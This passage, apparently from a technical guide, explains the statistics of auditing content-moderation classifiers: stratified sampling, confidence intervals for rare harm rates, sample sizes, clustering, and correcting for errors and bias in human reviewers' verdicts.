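Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on their crude keyword filter for toxic comments. To estimate the filter's recall, an auditor has to know how many toxic comments it left up. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues hid the labels and counted how many an auditor would have to uncover to estimate that rate to within 20% of its value. A language model trained on a separate set of labelled comments scored the rest and sorted them into groups.

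The best design needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did, while the worst saved none. Groups with equal numbers of comments worked better than groups covering equal ranges of scores. Using more groups helped when the auditor already knew the ideal way to divide the labels among them. When the auditor had to estimate this from pilot samples, adding groups eventually became wasteful because each one needed its own pilot.

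They then estimated how many personal attacks moderators had missed in six Reddit communities, using eight groups and 50 pilot labels in each. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. The method worked even though the model that formed the groups was trained on a different community and was therefore somewhat unsuitable.

An auditor can therefore use a second detector to form the groups, which could greatly improve the estimate of misses far from the cutoff. Suppose the second detector searches the 900,000 lowest-scoring messages in the invented service and picks out 10,000 that contain 800 of the 900 misses. If the operator makes these a separate group and applies Neyman's rule again, the standard error for 1,000 labels falls from 1,250 to about 730. A random sample would need nearly 5,000 labels to do as well. The operator still samples the messages the second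 detector didn't pick, so the estimate also accounts for the misses it overlooked.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Kumar and Raj cut the variance of accuracy estimates by more than 65% in several cases and needed up to 60% fewer labels. Fogliato and colleagues tested a general-purpose image classifier on many tasks. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling on one set of everyday images and about five times as efficient on photographs of cars, but no better on scenes from a video game-like environment. The gains were largest where the predictions separated correct answers from errors well. Stratified checks also suit text outside moderation. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) used stratified sampling to assess the accuracy of a tool that classifies the topic and tone of notes from about 22,000 interviews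 with Australian firms and other organisations.

Uneven sampling helps most when what is being measured is rare. Marchant and Rubinstein compared sampling methods on seven datasets, including card fraud and the matching of duplicate records. On one set of product listings, with more than 1,000 non-matches for every match, the mean squared error of the estimated F1 was at least ten times as high with random or proportional stratified sampling as with importance sampling. They also used 5,000 labels to estimate the curve of precision and recall at every cutoff. The curves from random samples varied too much to be useful for choosing a cutoff, while those from importance sampling stayed close to the true curve. On a balanced set of tweets, random sampling was competitive with importance sampling.

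In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two main approaches by dividing items into groups and then giving the items within each group unequal chances of being sampled. In the table, which shows some of their results, an efficiency of 2 means the method needs about half as many labels as random sampling, and a figure below 1 means it needs more.

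| Task | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 100 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

On the digits, the efficiency of importance sampling and the combined method ranged from about 7 to 14 across all settings. The model made few errors there, and its uncertainty predicted them well. On credit defaults, the efficiency of sampling by uncertainty fell to 0.81, so an auditor would have needed roughly a quarter more labels than with random sampling. On breast cancer, where the classifier's score determined each case's chance of being sampled, the efficiency of importance sampling ranged from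 0.81 to 1.09. Adding groups recovered most of the lost efficiency in both cases, although the combined method also fell below 1 in some of the credit tests. These figures come from repeated simulations and have margins of error of around 10% or more, so small differences between methods mean little.

The industrial classifier is the closest of these to a safety classifier, because it has rare errors and hundreds of thousands of items. Its results are encouraging, but an operator can't know in advance whether their own classifier's scores will be as informative. A sensible first audit would divide the items into groups and label a generous minimum number in each. Later audits would shift labels between groups as evidence accumulates.

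### Leaving out the weights

Weights are easily lost when someone saves the labelled items as a test set and a colleague later calculates error rates as if it were a random sample. In the invented service, the 1,000 labels divided by Neyman's rule would contain about ten harmful messages on average. Without weights, the operator would estimate that 1% of unflagged messages are harmful, when the true figure is 0.27%, and that recall is 39% instead of 70.7%. The unweighted figure also varies less from sample to sample, relative to its size, so repeating the audit would make the wrong answer look reliable.

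Some teams build uneven test sets because they want to compare models and don't need the error rate in live use. In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) had 14 volunteers train image classifiers for personal concepts such as "gourmet tuna". The system chose training images by uncertainty sampling. A random test sample from the pool of 100 million images would have contained too few examples of each concept, so the team used stratified sampling for the test set. When the aim is only to compare two models on such a test set, unweighted scores can be adequate, and they avoid the instability of very large weights.

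But leaving out the weights can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one update to the invented service would catch all 1,000 harmful messages in the band, another would catch the 1,700 that score below it, and both would produce the same number of false positives. The sample of 1,000 would contain about eight of the harmful messages the first update catches and about three of those the second catches. Without weights, the first update would look nearly three times as good, although the second would stop 700 more harmful messages.

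## How many borderline cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers at the invented service find 10 harmful messages among 100 that scored just below the cutoff. The best estimate of the harm rate there is 10%, but another 100 messages could easily have contained 6 harmful ones, or 15. The sample is large enough if every harm rate that fits the verdicts reasonably well would lead to the same decision about the cutoff.

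### Putting a range around a harm rate

A *confidence interval* is a range that a method produces from a sample. A 95% method produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of samples. Most textbooks teach this formula for a proportion:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of labels and *p̂* is the share that reviewers found harmful. If reviewers found 10 of 100 cases harmful, the formula gives a range of 4.1% to 15.9%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve.

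This formula for the margin of error works badly when the sample is small or harm is rare. The margin depends on *p̂*, the share of sampled cases that reviewers judge harmful, so a sample that happens to contain too little harm also produces an interval that is too narrow. If reviewers find nothing harmful, the margin is zero, as if the operator had proved that there is no harm.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the formula's 95% intervals contain a true rate of 0.5%. They contain it 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one positive item, about 15% of all samples. At 592 items, the upper limit for those samples falls just below 0.5%.

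AI researchers often use this formula on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of language models and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. *Bootstrap* intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in February 2026 that some ways of scoring benchmarks give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

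Bowyer and Arawjo both recommend the *Wilson interval* for a single proportion. If *x* is the number of harmful items and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

(*x* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*n p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4)

The Wilson interval contains every harm rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, *p̂*, with the standard error calculated from that harm rate instead of from *p̂*. Its centre is the share you would get by adding about four imaginary verdicts, half of them harmful. For 10 harmful verdicts in 100, the interval is 5.5% to 17.4%.

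The *Clopper-Pearson* or "exact" interval, which is 4.9% to 17.6% here, contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because it is usually wider than necessary. But they found that the Wilson interval can contain the true rate in only about 84% of samples when the expected number of harmful items per sample is well below one, so the exact interval is safer for the lowest-scoring messages.

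### Which decisions 200 verdicts can settle

Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 would add about 5 false positives for each extra harmful message caught if the harm rate is 17.4%, and about 17 if it is 5.5%. If reviewers also find 40 harmful messages among 100 that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, the Wilson interval for the harm rate in that range is 31% to 50%. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 would then remove between 1.0 and 2.2 false positives for each extra harmful message missed.

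| How many times as bad a miss is as a false positive | What the verdicts support |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.0 | raise the cutoff to 0.9 |
| 1.0 to 2.2 | undecided between 0.8 and 0.9 |
| 2.2 to 5 | keep the cutoff at 0.8 |
| 5 to 17 | undecided between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| More than 17 | lower the cutoff to 0.7 |

With a range of 5 to 17 false positives per catch, an operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false positive can stop labeling and lower the cutoff. An operator who considers it 12 times as bad needs more labels, because 12 falls inside the range. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the range's width. Finding 40 harmful messages in 400 would narrow it to between 6.5 and 12.5, which still isn't quite enough because it includes 12.

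The number of labels needed depends on how far the true harm rate is from the break-even rate, at which moving the cutoff brings no net benefit or loss. The next table shows roughly how many labels would give the operator an 80% chance of an interval that excludes the break-even rate, assuming the true harm rate below the cutoff is 10%. The last column shows the benefit of lowering the cutoff to 0.7, measured in false positives.

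| How many times as bad a miss is | Break-even harm rate | Labels needed | Benefit of lowering the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 45 | 41,000 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 165 | 11,000 |
| 12 | 7.7% | 1,130 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8,100 | 1,000 |

Choosing between two cutoffs takes the most labels when they perform almost equally well, but that is also when the wrong choice does the least harm. An operator who has read 1,000 messages and still can't choose between two cutoffs can usually pick either one and use the remaining labels elsewhere.

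### When reviewers find nothing

If the harm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers find no harm in *n* items, the operator can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/*n* (the *rule of three*).

If reviewers read 300 of the messages that scored below 0.2 and find nothing harmful, the harm rate in that group could still be as high as 1%, or 9,000 misses among its 900,000 messages. With the other groups unchanged, the system's false negative rate could be anywhere from 22% to 62%. The true harm rate in the group is 0.1%, and at that rate about three-quarters of samples of 300 would contain no harmful messages.

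The limit is also slightly optimistic compared with the intervals above, because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided exact interval for 0 in 300 has an upper limit of 1.2%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 prompts with no harmful reply. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that, but even if none of its prompts produces a harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.57%.

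A clean sample, meaning one with no harmful messages, is even weaker evidence that a rare harm has become rarer. Suppose an operator says that an update has cut the harm rate among unflagged messages from 0.1% to 0.05%. Kaur calculates that a clean sample of 520 messages is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly distinguishes the two. The sample would need about 4,600 messages for a clean result to be ten times as likely at the lower rate.

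### Estimating all the misses

With the best division of 1,000 labels in the last section, the estimate of the service's 2,700 misses had a standard error of 1,250. That gives a range of roughly 250 to 5,150 misses, or a recall of 56% to 96%. Many operators would want a standard error of about 10% of the total, or 270 misses, which would put recall between about 67% and 75%.

With random sampling, the number of labels needed for a relative standard error *e* is

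*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²)

where *p* is the harm rate among unflagged messages. Here *p* is 0.27% and *e* is 0.1, so the operator needs about 36,600 labels. When harm is rare, this amounts to sampling until reviewers have found about 100 misses. Dividing the labels among score groups by Neyman's rule reduces the number to about 21,300. With the second detector imagined in the last section, which picked out 800 of the 900 lowest-scoring misses, it would be about 7,300.

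Wei and colleagues aimed for about the same standard error, 10%, when they tested the keyword filter. That was enough to place the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives sample sizes for precision and recall, and points out that the sample size for recall is the number of harmful items, not the total number labelled. Confusing the two makes it easy to underestimate how many items must be labelled. Estimating a recall of 70% with a 95% interval of plus or minus five percentage points takes about 320 harmful items. At the invented service, where 0.92% of messages are harmful, a random sample would need about 35,000 messages to include that many.

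An operator can get more information from each human label by having a language model judge every item and using the human verdicts to correct its errors. Arawjo found that this made 100 human labels as useful as about 150 when the squared correlation between the model's judgments and people's was 0.4. He considers the model too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2. The language model may also misjudge the rare items that the classifier misses, so the gain could be smaller where the operator needs it most.

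### Samples worth less than their size

A hundred messages from 20 users may contain much less information than a hundred from 100 users. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items per user and *ρ*, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike the verdicts on one user's items are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different users' items, and 1 if each user's items all get the same verdict. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

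For example, with five messages from each of 20 users and a *ρ* of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so the 100 messages give as much information as 50 independent ones. If 10% of them are harmful, the Wilson interval widens to between 4.3% and 21%, which means between 4 and 22 false positives per extra harmful message caught.

Anglin also recommends widening the interval when there are few users. In her simulation of 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time when adjusted only for the design effect, and 94.7% of the time when also adjusted for the small number of people.

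The adjustment isn't always necessary. If the operator draws individual messages at random from last month's list to estimate last month's harm rate, the ordinary interval is valid however few users wrote the messages. The design effect matters if the operator samples whole accounts or conversations, or uses last month's messages to predict the harm rate among next month's users.

Near-duplicates can make such predictions even less reliable. Suppose 30 of the 100 messages are copies of one advertisement and the other 70 are unrelated. Reviewers will give all 30 copies the same verdict, so a single decision changes the estimated harm rate by 30 percentage points. The sample is then only as useful for predicting future traffic as about 10 independent messages. Putting the average number of copies into the formula would give about 71, because the average does not reflect the size of the one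 large group. The operator could instead report the advertisement's harm rate separately.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar effect on a school mathematics test that generates many versions of each problem from a template. Scores based on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. With so few templates, doubling the number of problems from each hardly helped.

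Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical *ρ* of about 0.03. An operator therefore has to estimate *ρ* from data. Qiu found that earlier results on the same test often predicted the loss of precision well, so they could use past reviews of the same classifier for the estimate.

A random sample is less informative when many messages have the same score. Suppose the classifier gives 4,000 of the 5,000 messages between 0.8 and 0.9 a score of exactly 0.85. A random sample of 100 would contain about 80 of these messages and 20 with other scores. The operator would learn a lot about the harm rate at 0.85 but little about the rate at 0.81. No cutoff could separate the 4,000 messages from one another, however many of them the operator labeled.

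Old labels also become less useful as traffic changes. Suppose reviewers read 100 messages from just below the cutoff each week and find 6, 8, 12 and then 14 harmful ones. Combining the four weeks gives 40 in 400, with an interval of 7.4% to 13.3%. If the harm rate is rising, this interval is too low for the current week, and it looks more precise than it should. The last week alone gives a wider interval of 8.5% to 22%, but that interval estimates the current rate.

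### Splitting the sample

A sample that is large enough overall may be too small for each language or type of harm. If the operator divides 100 messages equally among ten languages, and one of the ten Tagalog messages is harmful, the confidence interval for the Tagalog harm rate is 2% to 40%. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two languages, such as harm rates of 30% and 40%, takes about 350 labels in each language.

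The rule of three also applies to each group separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, gives the example of calculating an upper limit for a side effect within each age or gender group. In moderation, finding no threats in 100 messages from just below the cutoff is still consistent with a threat rate of 3%, or 300 threats among the 10,000 messages in that range. If the operator considers missing a threat as bad as 200 false positives, those 300 threats would be enough to decide where the cutoff should be.

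Comparing many groups makes a false discovery likely. If an operator tests 20 groups, each at 95% confidence, and all have the same harm rate as the rest of the traffic, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear different. Arawjo recommends the *Šidák correction* for a set of intervals that should all be right at once. With 20 intervals, it raises each one's confidence level to about 99.7%. That makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide, so keeping the original width takes about 2.4 times as many labels.

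### Looking repeatedly and choosing the best result

An operator who checks the results after every batch and stops once the interval excludes the break-even rate will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. If the harm rate is exactly at break-even, the chance of wrongly excluding it is about 5% with one look, 14% with five equally spaced looks, and 19% with ten. The operator can avoid this by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using a higher confidence level at each look. With five planned looks, 99% intervals keep the total risk to about 3%.

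A similar error occurs when an operator uses the same verdicts to choose a cutoff and to measure how well it works. Suppose the operator wants to flag messages at scores where at least 20% are harmful. Reviewers read 20 messages from each of ten narrow score slices between 0.7 and 0.8, and the true harm rate is 10% in every slice. At least one sample will still have about a 76% chance of containing four or more harmful messages, which would make its slice appear to meet the target. If the operator moved the cutoff to that slice and cited the same 20 verdicts as evidence, the reported rate would be high only by chance, and new labels from the slice would usually show a rate closer to 10%.

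The operator should therefore choose the cutoff with one set of labels and measure its performance with another. Near-copies of a message should stay together in one set, as should all messages from the same user, or the second set won't be a fair check. Qiu's initial split put versions of the same questions in both sets. After a cleaner split, the coverage of one group of intervals fell from 80% to 76%, although part of the drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions to learn from.

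### Planning a review

The sample sizes below are based on the invented service's harm rates and apply when items are independent, the operator analyzes the results only once, and reviewers' verdicts are correct. If the sample is clustered, the operator should multiply these sizes by the design effect. More labels reduce the effect of chance but don't correct mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

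| Question | Where to sample | Rough number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cutoff badly wrong? | just below and just above the cutoff | 100 on each side |
| Should the cutoff be lower, if a miss is 12 times as bad as a false positive? | just below the cutoff | 1,100 |
| What is the precision, to within 5 percentage points? | all flagged items, at random | 350 |
| Do harm rates at the cutoff differ by 10 points between two groups? | near the cutoff, separately for each group | 350 per group |
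| Is the harm rate among low-scoring items below 1%? | scores under 0.2, at random | 300, if none are harmful |
| Is it below 0.1%? | scores under 0.2, at random | 3,000, if none are harmful |
| How many misses are there, with a standard error of 10%? | all unflagged items | 21,300 with the best division by score, 36,600 at random |
| Does a newly chosen cutoff work as well as it seemed to? | the same ranges, using new items | as many as the original measurement needed |

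## Can reviewers' verdicts on borderline cases be trusted?

Reviewers' verdicts tend to be least reliable near the cutoff. Messages that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, and the written policy may not settle them.

### Where reviewers disagree

In *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic comments in French, people agreed with almost every label a machine had given with high confidence. But two people who labelled a sample of 500 comments agreed with each other on only about 90% of them, and one of the two marked nearly 10% as "maybe".

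*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of them. A small, older type of classifier correctly labelled 80% of the posts all three workers agreed on and 58% of the rest. Part of this gap is inevitable, since the "right" answer for a disputed post is usually whatever two of the three workers happened to choose.

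But disputed posts don't all score near the cutoff. When the classifier was wrong about a post on which the workers had split between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared people's disagreement about 1,000 items of possible hate speech with several measures of a language model's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.26 for the model's stated confidence, 0.31 for its consistency over ten attempts, and 0.34 for how evenly five copies with different instructions split. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 for images.

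The link between what people and models find difficult is much stronger for kinds of case than for single cases. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, had 1,854 people and six reasoning models choose which of two posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. The correlation between people's decision time and the length of the models' reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over each pairing of slurs. Messages near a classifier's cutoff therefore probably include a higher proportion of disputed ones than other messages do, along with many that people find easy.

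### Mistakes and disagreements about the rule

Two reviewers may disagree because one made a mistake or because they understand the rule differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, gaps in the policy and differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. Some people misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't cover whether that was acceptable.

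Values also differed between groups. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject, millennials were more likely than older people to call the reply unsafe. Better training can fix misunderstandings and a clearer policy can fill gaps, but when reviewers' values differ, somebody has to decide whose values count. Oesterling and her colleagues admit that policy gaps and value differences are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

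Much of the disagreement over hate speech seems to be about where to draw the line. The HateXplain workers highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that, on posts the workers split between hateful and offensive, pairs who chose different labels shared about as many highlighted words as pairs who agreed. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. With three workers per post, the study can't rule out that some were careless, but most evidently noticed the same things.

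*ToxiREX* (2026) asked annotators why they had disagreed. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment.

Adding reviewers can correct careless mistakes, but it can't settle a case that the policy has no rule for. If 60% of careful reviewers would call a message harassment, a majority vote of a large panel will nearly always be "harmful", which makes the answer look far more certain than it is. Disputed labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *GLiGuard* (2026) traced a substantial share of a guard model's apparent errors to reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong.

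### How reviewers' errors distort the harm rate

Suppose reviewers at the invented service correctly label 90% of harmful messages and 90% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 messages from just below the cutoff, 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. Reviewers label 90 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones as harmful, so the harm rate appears to be 18% instead of 10%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.7 therefore appears to add 4.6 false positives for each extra catch, but it actually adds 9. An operator who considers a miss six times as bad as a false positive would lower the cutoff when they should leave it unchanged.

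The same reviewers would barely distort the measured harm rate just above the cutoff. A true rate of 40% would appear as 42%, because the harmful messages they miss nearly offset the harmless ones they mark as harmful. Below the cutoff, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, so the accuracy of the measured rate depends mostly on how often reviewers mark a harmless message as harmful.

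| Harmful messages that reviewers call harmful | Harmless messages that reviewers call harmful | Apparent harm rate (true rate 10%) | Apparent false positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 2% | 10.8% | 8.3 |
| 70% | 2% | 8.8% | 10.4 |

Far below the cutoff, harmful messages are so rare that even excellent reviewers' mistakes can greatly inflate the estimated harm rate. Among messages scoring below 0.2, where one in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers who are right 99% of the time would report a harm rate of 1.1%. The operator would estimate about 9,900 misses in that group instead of 900. A second person can reduce this error by judging every message that the first called harmful, without knowing why it was chosen. If the two make their errors independently, both will wrongly flag only one harmless message in 10,000, and the apparent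 harm rate falls to 0.11%. The second person would have to read only about one message in 90.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the operator knows how often reviewers are wrong, they can work backwards to the true harm rate. Let *Se* (sensitivity) be the share of harmful messages that reviewers call harmful, and *Sp* (specificity) the share of harmless messages that they call harmless. With a true harm rate of *h*, the apparent rate is

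apparent rate = *Se* × *h* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen (1978) published as a correction for medical screening tests:

*h* = (apparent rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 10%, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the accuracy figures, so an operator who guesses them can get almost any result. The next table starts from the same apparent rate of 18%.

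| Assumed accuracy on both kinds of message | Corrected harm rate | False positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.4% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 85% | 4.3% | 22 |
| 80% | −3.3% | impossible |

A negative rate at least suggests that the guess is wrong, because reviewers who called 20% of harmless messages harmful would probably have called more than 18% of the sample harmful.

Measuring accuracy is better than guessing it, but small checks leave a lot of uncertainty. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

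The invented service would have the same problem. If reviewers were perfect, 100 verdicts on messages just below the cutoff would give an estimate of the harm rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the operator measures their accuracy on 50 harmful and 50 harmless messages, the harm rate corrected for their errors has a standard error of 6.8 points. About half of the variance comes from testing reviewers on only 50 harmless messages.

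The accuracy figures must also come from messages similar to those under review, as Edwards and colleagues stress for medical tests. Reviewers who are right about 99% of obvious insults may be right about only 85% of borderline ones. To measure accuracy near the cutoff, the operator needs a more reliable verdict on some borderline messages, such as one from the people who wrote the policy. If even they can't agree on a message, it has no right answer and can't be used to measure reviewers' accuracy.

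### How the setting changes judgment

People tend to judge a message by comparison with the others they have seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw a constant mix didn't change. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue.

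The same thing happened in a task closer to moderation. Participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

At the invented service, 65% of flagged messages are harmful, compared with only 10% of messages just below the cutoff. Moderators who are used to flagged messages might therefore label too many of the messages just below the cutoff as harmful. If they review each side of the cutoff as a separate batch, they may adjust their standards to each batch and make the two harm rates look closer than they are. Adjusting could also hide progress, because reviewers might start to label milder messages as harmful as serious ones become rarer.

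Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, such as looking for one object among many, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare. Looking for one threatening line in a long conversation is more like visual search, while deciding whether an insult is bad enough to remove is more like judging the dots. An operator can't safely assume either effect will dominate.

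Seeing the classifier's output can also sway reviewers, as the first section described, and they may not notice. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw a language model's suggestions felt more confident in their answers than those who worked unaided, but they weren't any faster.

New York's Regents exams, which students take to graduate from high school, show what can happen when reviewers know the cutoff and care about the result. Teachers marked exams from their own school, and the main pass mark was 65 out of 100. In maths and science, different teachers had to re-mark the open-ended questions of anyone who scored between 60 and 64. Andrews (2016) reports that students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English.

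In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and compared it with the actual scores near them. They estimated that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking these exams, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

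Re-marking wasn't the only cause of the inflation, because teachers also inflated scores in subjects where the rules didn't require re-marking. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to help their students. Content reviewers rarely know who wrote a message, so they have less reason to bend the rules, but developers who review their own classifier may want it to do well. The re-marking was also one-sided, because narrow fails got a second look that could turn them into passes, but narrow passes didn't get one. Rechecking only the flagged messages near a cutoff is one-sided in the same way.

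### Making verdicts more reliable

Blind review, in which reviewers can't see the scores, has the strongest evidence. It removes the suggestion that swayed Schroeder's annotators and the knowledge that let the Regents markers favour one side of the pass mark. Reviewers shouldn't see one another's verdicts either. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a short paper from Google, suggest an experiment in which only some reviewers see earlier verdicts. If an experiment isn't possible, an auditor can compare two teams before and after one of them changes its procedure.

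Mixing in obvious cases and random ones should keep reviewers' standards steadier. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from Levari's experiments, where people who saw a constant mix didn't change their judgments. The operator should therefore use the same mix in every review and leave out the added messages when calculating the band's harm rate.

Double review reduces careless errors. Two people judge each message separately, and a third decides if they disagree. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the final verdict is right 97.2% of the time. Reviewers would then measure the true harm rate of 10% as 12.2%, or 7.2 false positives per extra catch. The third reviewer reads only 18% of the messages. But double review doesn't help if all three misread the policy in the same way. The Regents rules already required two independent markers for each essay, with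 a third if their marks were far apart, and the scores were still inflated.

The third reviewer should work blind too. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a test of software that writes personalised content, a third reviewer judged 201 disputed items without seeing the earlier human scores or a language model's scores. The paper also reports how well the first two reviewers agreed before anyone settled their disputes. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers mostly agreed or needed hundreds of tie-breaks.

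Known-answer items are messages whose verdict is already established, and the operator hides them among the rest. Schroeder and her colleagues used items on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot, and annotators still failed 11.6% of these checks. Such items help identify reviewers who aren't paying attention or have misunderstood the task. But because they are easy, they overstate reviewers' accuracy on borderline messages, so the operator shouldn't put the results into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

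Reviewers also need a way to say that the policy doesn't settle a case. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people gave 501,540 ratings of online comments. They chose "It depends on the context" 27% of the time and removal 15% of the time. If the form had forced a yes or a no, the removal rate could have been anywhere from 15% to 43%.

Suppose reviewers of 100 messages from just below the cutoff find 6 harmful, 86 harmless and 8 that the policy doesn't cover. Lowering the cutoff to include these messages would add about 16 false positives for each extra harmful message caught if those 8 are all acceptable, and about 6 if they are all violations. An operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false positive can lower the cutoff either way. One who considers it 10 times as bad must first decide what the policy should say about such messages, and labelling more of them won't help. Reviewers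 should also record whether the policy was unclear or they just needed to see more of the conversation, because these problems have different solutions.

### Measuring agreement

Double review also shows how consistent the reviewers are. The simplest measure is the share of messages on which they agree, but reviewers who call nearly everything harmless will agree often by chance. *Kappa* adjusts for this:

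κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Yang and colleagues calculate kappa separately for each question on a reviewer's form. In their example, which uses made-up data on three reviewers and 1,528 products, overall kappa was 0.48, but it was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another. When reviewers agree on most questions and hardly at all on one, the problem is probably the question itself. They also propose comparing error rates between teams, using a t-test for two teams and an analysis of variance for more. These tests can reveal a team that applies the policy unusually, but not an error that every team makes.

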